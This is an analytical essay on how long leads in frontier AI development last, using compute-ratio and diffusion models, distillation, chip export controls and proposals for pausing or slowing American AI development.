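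In this growth model, a poorer follower benefits from copying but never catches up. If it starts far behind, it grows quickly and then slows to the leader's pace. The pattern for open-weight AI models looks similar. Their lag behind the frontier fell a lot up to early 2025, with little clear progress since. But that isn't strong evidence for the growth model, because the same pattern could appear if the leader had more compute, even if copying never became harder.

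DeepSeek's quick copy of o1's reasoning fits the model less well, because DeepSeek was already close to the frontier. A new idea can be among the easiest to copy if discovering it depended mainly on trying it at scale. The model's assumption is more plausible for the many smaller improvements that remain after a follower has copied the obvious ones.

### Do trailing firms try harder?

A follower's incentives matter as well as its costs. Reinganum (1983) showed that a challenger can have more reason to innovate than the leader when nobody knows who will succeed first. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from its current product, and a new product would earn its inventor $150 million a year. The challenger would gain the full $150 million, but the leader would gain only $50 million because the new product would replace its current one.

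Lerner (1997) found support for this in the disk drive industry, where the company with the highest storage density could take customers from the others. Firms that trailed the leader tended to innovate more. The argument weakens if the leader expects a rival to replace its product anyway, because it then stands to lose $100 million by waiting. In other models of such races, firms that fall too far behind give up.

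AI companies seem to be in a close race. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their own models every few months, so wanting to protect existing products doesn't appear to slow them down much. Even if followers try harder, they have to overcome the leaders' larger budgets. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) contrasts the standard view that imitation wears down early leads with the possibility that an AI leader's advantages compound.

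### How far the comparison holds

The industrial studies probably overstate the cost of copying AI. An imitator in the chemical industry had to build its own factory, and the 65% figure includes that cost. An AI model is software, so anyone who has the weights can copy it exactly for almost nothing. A follower without the weights has to pay for a training run, but that seems to be a small part of the total cost.

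Patents also matter less in AI, where companies rely mainly on secrecy and speed. Mansfield reports that patents raised imitation costs by a median of about 30% for prescription drugs but only about 7% in electronics and machinery, and that rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, the largest group of industries also rated lead time above patents as protection for new products, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.8.

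Secrets are hard to keep when researchers change jobs often, as they do in AI. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves can tell the new employer which experiments failed, which published reports rarely mention. But Cohen and Levinthal's warning still applies, because one person seldom knows how every part of a large training system works.

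The biggest difference is that a rival can train its own model on a language model's answers, a method called distillation. This has no close equivalent in the older studies, because a rival could take a machine apart to see how it worked but couldn't use it to produce training material for its replacement. Distillation may let a follower skip experiments without learning why the leader's methods work.

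In one respect, the studies may make copying an AI model look too easy. The imitators in the 1981 sample were trying to match a fixed product, and a chemical company could still sell a copy that arrived two years late. A follower that takes two years to match an AI model has to compete with several newer ones, so it has to pay for speed as well. For the same reason, Levin and colleagues asked what it would cost to duplicate an innovation in time to affect the market, and in some lines of business managers said no amount of money would be enough.

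## Simple models of how long a lead lasts

A follower in AI has to catch up quickly as well as cheaply. Two simple models translate falling costs into the number of months a lead lasts. In the first, the follower trails because it has less compute. In the second, it also learns from the leader, but has less to learn as it gets closer.

### The compute-ratio formula

The simpler model is arithmetic worked out here, not a published result. Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability with training compute *C*, and on that date the follower has only *C*/*r*. Each year, the compute needed for that level falls by a factor *a*, and the follower's compute grows by a factor *b*. After *t* years, the level takes *C*/*a*^*t* FLOP and the follower has *C* × *b*^*t*/*r*. The follower draws level with the leader's old model when these are equal, which happens when (*ab*)^*t* = *r*. The lag in years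 is therefore

*lag* = ln *r* / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute (*r* = 10), the lags are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year | Follower's compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10.2 months | 25.2 months |
| 10-fold | 7.1 months | 12.0 months |
| 60-fold | 4.8 months | 6.7 months |

The three values of *a* cover the range of central estimates from past models, and fivefold is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of frontier training runs. The highest value of *a* is 20 times the lowest, but using the highest instead of the lowest only halves the lag for a follower whose compute keeps growing. The dispute over how fast costs fall matters much more for a follower whose compute can't grow.

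A follower with a fixed dollar budget falls between the two columns, because its money buys more compute each year. At the 4.5-fold yearly gain in the earlier three-developer example, a tenfold difference in budget means a lag of ln 10/ln 4.5 years, or about 18 months.

The formula assumes that the follower gets better methods as soon as they exist and needs no time to train, test and release a model. Both assumptions make the estimated lag too short.

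### A shorter lag with the same gap

As in that example, the leader keeps *r* times as much effective compute if both developers' compute grows at the same rate and both use the same methods. With *r* = 10, *a* = 60 and *b* = 5, the leader keeps ten times as much even though the follower is less than five months behind, because the leader's effective compute grows 300-fold a year and so grows tenfold in that time.

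This changes if some of the fall in costs helps only followers, as distillation does. Suppose the follower's costs fall tenfold a year, while the leader's methods improve only threefold. The lag is still 7.1 months, but the leader's effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, or about fivefold in 7.1 months. The leader still has ten times as much raw compute as the follower, but only about five times as much effective compute.

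### Secret methods and faster-growing budgets

A secret method that makes the leader's compute *s* times as productive has the same effect as *s* times as much compute, so *r* becomes *r* × *s*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, a secret method with *s* = 3 adds 3.4 months to the lag. The extra lag disappears if the method leaks.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give some idea of how large *s* might be. They collected compute estimates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for compute and release date, they estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. In the formula, those advantages would correspond to 2.6 and 12.6 months.

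A frontier developer's advantage over its closest rivals is probably much smaller than 61-fold, because that figure comes from a comparison with small developers. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency differences mattered mostly for smaller models, while compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a company's average is a poor guide to its best model.

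Company-specific methods also affect which value of *a* to use. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues attribute this about equally to shared progress and to company-specific methods. Without those private methods, a follower's costs would have fallen more slowly, so an *a* estimated from the most efficient models at each date may be too high for that follower.

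The lag also grows if the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's. For example, with *a* = 10, if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, the leader's advantage grows by two-thirds every year.

| Year the leader reaches a new level | Leader's compute advantage | Time until the follower reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 8.1 months |
| 1 | 17-fold | 9.9 months |
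| 2 | 28-fold | 11.7 months |
| 3 | 46-fold | 13.5 months |

The follower still reaches every level, but the lag grows by 1.8 months each year. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders can sustain exponential growth in spending for only a limited time. But if the leader's growth slowed to threefold in year 3, the lag would stay at 13.5 months. It would shrink only if the follower's compute grew faster than the leader's.

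An industry-wide slowdown in compute growth could also lengthen the lag, because *a* may depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress and that new ideas get harder to find. In such a model, ln *a* is proportional to the growth rate of research compute when growth is steady. If that rate and the growth rate of the follower's training compute both halved, *a* would eventually fall from 10 to 3.2 and *b* from 5 to 2.2. The lag behind a leader with ten times the compute would double, from 7.1 to 14.1 months. The forecast leaves out research labour, including any that AI systems provide, so the effect of a slowdown could be smaller.

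### What a measured lag implies

The formula also works in reverse. A known lag implies a compute ratio of

*r* = (*ab*)^*lag*

Open-weight models trail by about four months in Epoch AI's average and by around nine on private tests. With *b* = 5, these lags imply the following ratios:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | 4-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 19 |
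| 60-fold | 6.7 | 72 |

These are the ratios that would produce the lag if compute were the only difference between the developers. They don't measure how many chips either one has. If the leader has a secret method, the implied *r* includes its effect. The implied *r* will be too low if the follower distils the leader's model or tunes its own for the test, or if the leader waits months before releasing its models.

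Spending figures allow a rough check of the formula. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 23 times the $216 million that Z.ai disclosed for the year to June 2025. With *r* = 23 and *b* = 5, the formula gives a lag of 13.9 months at *a* = 3, 9.6 at *a* = 10 and 6.6 at *a* = 60. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in 2026. A lag that short might mean that Z.ai's costs fall very fast, or that it gets a lot of help from the leaders' models. But the comparison may not show anything, because the spending figures are a year or two older than the model and cover much more than its training run.

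### When a compute advantage shows

A lasting advantage in compute doesn't always produce a lasting difference in performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a follower with a fixed budget and a leader whose budget keeps growing, both of whom benefit from better chips and methods. In this model, the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, provided that more compute never lowers the score.

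On measures without an upper limit, the gap usually doesn't close. Suppose effective compute, *C*, grows tenfold a year for the follower and 50-fold for the leader. The leader's log *C* ends up about 1.7 times the follower's, so the difference between their values of log log *C* settles at a constant. For most measures without a limit, the gap therefore closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, and very few do. The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues is proportional to log *C*, so on that scale this follower would fall further behind every year.

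The same improvement can look different on two measures. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants the model to complete the longest possible task alone. The first engineer will eventually see almost no difference between the leader's model and the follower's, but the second will continue to see one.

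For an invented example, suppose both developers start with models that make mistakes in 2% of steps. The follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the leader's 50-fold. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If a single mistake ruins a task, the two models develop as follows:

| Year | Follower's errors per 10,000 steps | Leader's errors per 10,000 steps | Follower's longest task at 50% success | Leader's longest task at 50% success |
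|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 34 steps | 34 steps |
| 2 | 98 | 60 | 70 steps | 115 steps |
| 5 | 34 | 10 | 204 steps | 705 steps |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1,200 steps | 14,300 steps |

The difference between the leader's and follower's error rates rises to 38 per 10,000 steps in year 2, then falls to about 5 by year 10. Over the same period, the leader goes from completing tasks of the same length as the follower to completing tasks 12 times as long. If the leader instead kept a constant tenfold advantage in effective compute, it could always complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the follower could.

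The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that error rates keep falling at the same pace for a decade, which may not be true. But it shows why a follower could seem to catch up on exams while falling behind on long projects.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The compute-ratio formula treats the fall in costs as something that happens to the follower whatever the leader does. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes part of the follower's progress depend on the leader. Gan, an economist, wanted to know how long one country could pause frontier AI development before a rival caught up. In this model, the follower advances in two ways:

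*follower's speed* = *v* + *d* × *G*

Here *v* is the speed of the follower's own research and *G* is its distance from the leader on a scale of capability. The second term is diffusion, or knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the speed *v* + *dG*. Starting from an initial gap *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

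*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *v*/*d*) × exp(−*dt*) − *v*/*d*

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time in months:

*T* = (1/*d*) ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *dG*₀/*v*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 4, diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's speed.

Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead and both developers advance by 2 points a month, so the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago. Gan calls these six months the raw lead. The follower gains 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, so diffusion closes a share *d* = 1.6/12, or 13.3%, of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 8.3 points in the first six months. Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so the last 3.7 points take another six months. Catching up takes about 12 months, twice the raw lead.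 A follower that gained all 2 points a month from its own research would need six months.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. This ratio is close to 1 when diffusion is negligible and rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's growth model, too, catching up slows as the follower gets closer to the leader.

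### Where the 81% comes from

Gan took the model's figures for the raw lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States and would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It says catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The group doesn't show a calculation behind these judgements.

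Gan chose a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, then solved for the rest. In the full version of the model, compute doubles every six months and research speeds up as AI models improve. In the solution, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

That 81% is not a measurement. It is the share that diffusion must have if the two estimates are right and the follower behaves as the equation says. In the simpler version with constant speeds, Gan shows how much the share depends on the raw lead for the same 12-month catch-up time:

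| Raw lead | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | Diffusion's share of initial progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% |

The assumed catch-up time matters just as much. With a six-month lead and a catch-up time of eight months instead of 12, the share would be about 45%. The 12-month assumption behind the 81% is harder to check than the length of the lead, because no leader has halted for long enough for anyone to observe a catch-up time.

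The share is also a poor measure of distillation alone, because diffusion in the model includes everything a follower learns from the leader, such as published methods and ideas that spread when researchers change jobs.

### When the follower overtakes

A leader that slows down without stopping may keep its lead. If it advances at a constant speed *w*, the gap moves towards (*w* − *v*)/*d*, where the leader and follower advance at the same speed. The follower therefore never overtakes a leader whose speed is at least *v*, the speed of the follower's own research, but it eventually overtakes a slower one unless the leader reaches some final goal first.

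In the example above, the follower gains 0.4 points a month from its own research. If the leader slows from 2 points a month to 1, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4.5 and stays there. The follower never overtakes the leader, but if the leader later halts, the follower will catch up in about seven months rather than 12. If the leader instead slows to 0.3 points a month, the follower overtakes it after 21 months.

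In Gan's full calibration, the leader can slow down a lot without losing its lead. At full speed it puts half its compute into capability research, but it needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead. If it puts 0.5% into capability research and a quarter into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower's own research is very weak in this calibration, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That weakness follows from the same assumed targets as the 81% figure.

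During a pause, growing compute shortens the time a follower would need to catch up, even though the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both countries agree to pause, but the follower secretly restarts. If it restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Its research is faster after a longer wait because it has more chips.

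The effect is stronger for a follower that relies less on diffusion. Gan kept the six-month lag and varied the mix:

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Catch-up time after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
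| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

The follower in the last row needs less time than the leader took to make the same progress, because it has more compute now than the leader had then. A follower that is six months behind could therefore need 12 months to draw level, or less than five, depending on how it has kept up so far.

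### Telling the models apart

Most published lags don't show whether the compute-ratio formula or Gan's model is more accurate. If both developers grow steadily, the formula gives a constant lag, and so does Gan's model once the gap has settled. The fairly flat lag of open-weight models since early 2025 is consistent with both.

The models predict different catch-up times when a leader stops. In the compute-ratio formula, the follower's costs keep falling at the same rate, so it catches up in exactly the time it was behind. In Gan's calibration, it needs twice as long. A long halt by all the leading developers would test this directly, but the result would be clear only if the follower's compute kept growing at its usual rate.

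The formula and Gan's model can be tested without anyone stopping, because they predict different lags as leaders' budgets grow. If the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's, the formula predicts that the lag will lengthen every year without limit. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the lag settles at (1 − *v*/*w*)/*d* months, which cannot exceed 1/*d*. With *d* at 10.6%, the maximum is 9.4 months, however far the leader pulls ahead in compute. A lag well over a year for a follower that still has good access to the leader's models and methods would be evidence against Gan's figures.

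In Gan's equation, even a follower that did no research would stay at most 9.4 months behind the frontier by absorbing what the leader does. This is a weakness, because Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that firms need research of their own to use what others discover. If *d* fell along with the follower's own research, a weak follower would drop much further behind than the equation allows.

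Better figures for followers' compute would also help. At *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, a six-month lag implies that the leader has about seven times the follower's effective compute. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research achieves only what about a sixtieth of the leader's compute would, and diffusion makes up the difference. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Gan's refers to research compute and assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. But if a follower with a sixtieth of the leader's compute stayed only six months behind for years, that would be hard to explain without a lot of diffusion from the leader.

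Models withheld from the public may provide a natural experiment, because followers can't query them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on one hacking test within about four months. This suggests followers can make fast progress without access to the best model, but Z.ai could still query weaker Claude models and read published research. Comparing how quickly followers match restricted and unrestricted models, across many capabilities, would give a better estimate of *d*.

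The compute-ratio formula can produce a similar delay if *a* depends partly on the leader. Suppose a follower's costs fall tenfold a year while it can learn from new frontier models, but only threefold a year once the leader halts. With *r* = 10 and *b* = 5, the follower is 7.1 months behind when the leader halts and needs 10.2 months to catch up. The published estimates of *a* all come from years in which the leaders kept advancing, so they don't measure how far *a* would fall if the leaders stopped.

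## What can lengthen a lead: feedback, secrecy and compute

The compute-ratio formula leaves out the possibility that being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. A better model can bring in more money for chips and help build the next model. Leaders can also keep models to themselves, and governments can limit what followers can buy. Any of these could make a lead larger or longer than the formula implies.

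### Leads that compound

Sytsma, writing for the American research organisation RAND, modelled two economies competing in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace people in any kind of work. The model follows three gaps between leader and follower. *X* is the gap in technology (how good the AI is), *Z* the gap in deployment (how widely each economy uses it) and *H* the gap in hardware, all on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change like this:

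*dX*/*dt* = λ₁*X* + β*Z*

*dZ*/*dt* = ρ*X* + λ₂*Z*

Here β is how much wider use improves the technology, through the data and experience it produces, and ρ is how much better technology widens use. If λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, imitation closes a fixed share of each gap every year. The gaps then shrink to nothing if λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ, and grow without limit if it is smaller. For example, if imitation closes 20% of each gap a year, the gaps grow when βρ is above 0.04.

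When hardware is scarce, the leader can't run more AI than its chips allow, so *H* replaces *Z* in the first equation. The leader reinvests its extra income in hardware at rate μ, while the follower closes the hardware gap at rate λ₃ by building its own. If capital moves quickly, the gaps now close when λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is greater than βμ.

One of Sytsma's illustrations shows that a small change in reinvestment can determine whether the gap shrinks or grows. It sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the leader would run away because βρ (0.08) exceeds λ₁λ₂ (0.0225). Scarce hardware prevents this, but the gap then halves only about once every 30 years. If the leader reinvested slightly more, raising μ above roughly 0.064, the gap would grow even with scarce hardware.

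Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs, but in half of all runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the initial head start, which varied from 3 to 24 months, hardly affected how many runs converged, because even a two-year head start fades below the threshold, while three months can be enough for a lasting lead above it.

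These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in five-eighths of the runs. In those runs, a lead in technology feeds on itself by assumption, and the gaps always grow. It follows that more than half of the remaining runs converged. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two depended on the learning loop alone. Sytsma found no precedents for β and ρ and used the full range from 0 to 1 for both.

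Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective policy was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its investment in hardware. The table gives the share of runs in which this policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

| Strength of the restrictions | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
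| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

Acting earlier helped most where technology reinforced itself, raising the success rate of strong restrictions from 11.5% of runs to about a quarter. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action, but the last column doesn't support that well. In those runs, strong restrictions worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong restrictions tripled the success rate. Today's followers may also be unable to use this policy, since American companies and their allies make most of the advanced chips.

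In a footnote, Sytsma raises the best objection to the runaway result. If followers caught up faster the further behind they fell, the gap would grow very large but stay finite. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's growth model has a similar effect built in, because copying is cheapest for the followers with the most left to copy.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The self-reinforcing case has some basis in current practice, since developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If this makes the frontier accelerate, a follower that stays the same number of months behind will fall further behind in capability. Suppose the frontier is moving at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its speed doubles every year. A follower that retraces the leader's path six months later is 6 points behind now, 12 in a year and 24 in two.

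Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such an acceleration could sustain itself without more people or chips. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has to raise the rate of further gains by more than 1%. It can do so in two ways, which add up:

*effect of past discoveries* + (*effect of efficiency on capability* × *effect of capability on research*) > 1

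The first term is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the rest has to come from better AI doing better research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, based on how much engineers say the tools help them, though they say the figure seems to be rising.

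Feedback can favour the leader even below that threshold. If each point makes research 9% more productive, a model 8 points better would roughly double productivity, and 8 points is the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models this year. But this helps the leader only if the follower can't use the better model too, and a rival's engineers often can once it is on sale. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models as tools for their own research, as well as for distillation. The leader's private advantage therefore comes mainly from the models it hasn't released and the computing it can devote to research.

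A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration. AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and some ideas need very large tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used company data to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. Labour was a good substitute in the baseline model but hardly a substitute at all in a version that allowed for ever-larger frontier experiments. If the second model is right, extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The data on research computing and wages were too limited to show which model is right. The newer model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out both training and experimental bottlenecks, so it can't settle the question either.

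Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic that research can speed up despite a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need and shorten training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can do more and more research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough, because much past progress may have come from methods that help only in larger training runs. If so, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose a major source of gains. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at about 15%. He also thinks a chip shortage may be less of a limit on progress that comes from better data, such as new practice environments for reinforcement learning.

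A compute bottleneck doesn't necessarily help followers, though. It would slow the leader's acceleration, but it would also prevent followers from using automated researchers to make up for a lack of chips. Followers would gain more from methods that spread easily. Ho points out that if other developers can readily replicate an innovation, they catch up soon after the breakthrough, and this applies whether a person or an AI system found the idea.

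### Models kept from the public

Most published lags start on the day the leader releases a model, which may be months after the model was ready. The follower may wait too, so

*measured lag* = *true lag* − *leader's delay* + *follower's delay*

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in May. A follower finishes an equally good model in August and releases it in September. The lag between releases is four months, but the follower reached that level seven months after the leader. If both delays stay the same from year to year, the error is constant and doesn't affect the trend. If leaders start waiting longer to release their models, the measured lag will shrink even though followers are no closer.

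Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of 2026. Anthropic announced it in April but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic reported that Firefox had fixed more security bugs in the previous month with the model's help than in all of 2025. A count of only publicly available models would have missed this capability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test about four months after the April announcement. If Anthropic had its model for longer before announcing it than Z.ai had GLM-5.3, the true lag on that test was longer by the difference.

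Followers also keep models back, as Alibaba does with its best language models, and Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases. Comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones therefore miss some of the followers' best work, which makes the lag look longer than it is. Nobody has published enough about internal models to say which error is bigger. The AI Futures Project's plan for regulation includes having outside auditors evaluate companies' internal models. If the auditors published when models reached given scores, they would remove much of the uncertainty.

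Holding a model back leaves it with fewer customers, so the leader earns less revenue and gets less feedback from use. This weakens the loops that drive Sytsma's model. Keeping a method secret works only until somebody leaks it, and secrecy offers little protection from theft. The AI Futures Project judges that American AI companies are far from able to keep out another country's intelligence services. If that is right, China could obtain a new capability almost as soon as an American company developed it, whether or not the company had released it to the public.

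Secrecy at least prevents distillation, and it means only the company can use the model for research. A leader that expected its models to greatly speed up research would therefore have more reason to delay releasing them. The measured lag would then become less reliable just when the capability gap was growing fastest.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* sets a goal of a 12- to 24-month lead over China. With that lead, China would have nothing similar to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Achieving it depends on governments stopping Chinese labs from both getting American chips and distilling American models.

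On chips, the paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tighter.

Taken alone, an 11-fold advantage isn't enough for the lead Anthropic hopes for. In the compute-ratio formula, if the follower's costs fall tenfold a year and its compute grows fivefold, an 11-fold advantage gives a lag of 7.4 months. Even if costs fall only threefold a year, the lag is 10.6 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months requires the measures to slow the follower's growth as well:

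| Follower's costs fall | Follower's compute grows | Lag with an 11-fold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 7.4 months |
| 3-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10.6 months |
| 3-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 16 months |
| 10-fold a year | Not at all | 12.5 months |
| 3-fold a year | Not at all | 26 months |

The third row shows roughly what success might look like, with less distillation slowing the fall in costs and tighter controls slowing the growth in compute. However, the ratio is for whole countries, and China could concentrate its chips in one or two developers.

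The existing controls have large gaps. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, more than ten times what Z.ai spent on research computing in the year to June 2025. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out in May.

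Measures against distillation were at an earlier stage. By May, the White House science office had issued a memo and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic was still asking Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for companies to share information about them. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers on how to defend their models.

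Anthropic would benefit from most of what its paper recommends. The measures would handicap competitors that sell similar models for less, and Anthropic also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. Tian Feng's complaint about kicking away the ladder was about the company's distillation claims, but it also applies to these recommendations. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate of 12 to 24 months, so outsiders can't check how much it depends on optimistic assumptions about enforcement.

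In the paper, Anthropic also answers two common criticisms of export controls. One is that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced ones. The other is that scarcity forces Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes a lot of computing, so a developer with more chips will find more of these methods. This is plausible, but the record of open-weight models gives the critics some support. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, Chinese developers kept pace with the frontier for 13 months with less than twice the recorded training compute. Distillation may have contributed to that, so it is hard to predict what either chip controls or measures against distillation would achieve alone.

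### Spending the lead

A leader can also choose to slow down, but its lead limits how long it can do so before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American AI development on 5 August 2026, mainly to reduce the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. It judges that China is 4 to 8 months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and Gan's model uses this judgement as a starting point. The group concludes that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

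The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options is a temporary halt, during which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because rivals could read the published work, a company would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research. A leader held to the 5% limit wouldn't necessarily lose its lead. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead with less than 1% of its compute in capability research, though Gan built the model around the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

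Another option is to limit the feedback directly by letting companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI contributes little to research and a large effect if it contributes a lot, so the group hopes that people who doubt the feedback could accept the rule too. But it could give an advantage to a follower that isn't bound by it. If China is only 4 to 8 months behind, its best models are better than American models from nine months ago, so Chinese researchers could be working with better AI than American researchers are allowed to use.

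The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down might shorten a lead less than it seems, or even lengthen it. If American companies advance more slowly, followers have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. The companies could also use the extra time to improve security, so that much more capable models would be harder to steal when they did build them. If they raced ahead with poor security, their lead could be short and end with a theft.

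Deciding when to slow down is harder. The group is confident that it will be time to do so once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then. An early slowdown uses up months of lead that might be more useful later, when research is moving faster and AI systems can do more of the safety work. But if a government waits, AI may already be past the danger point by the time officials agree that it has reached it.

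As a safeguard, the group says the United States could speed up again if China looked likely to take the lead. That would work only if American officials knew how close China was. Lags measured from release dates wouldn't reflect a strong model that a Chinese developer was using internally, and its researchers might use the model for months before releasing it.
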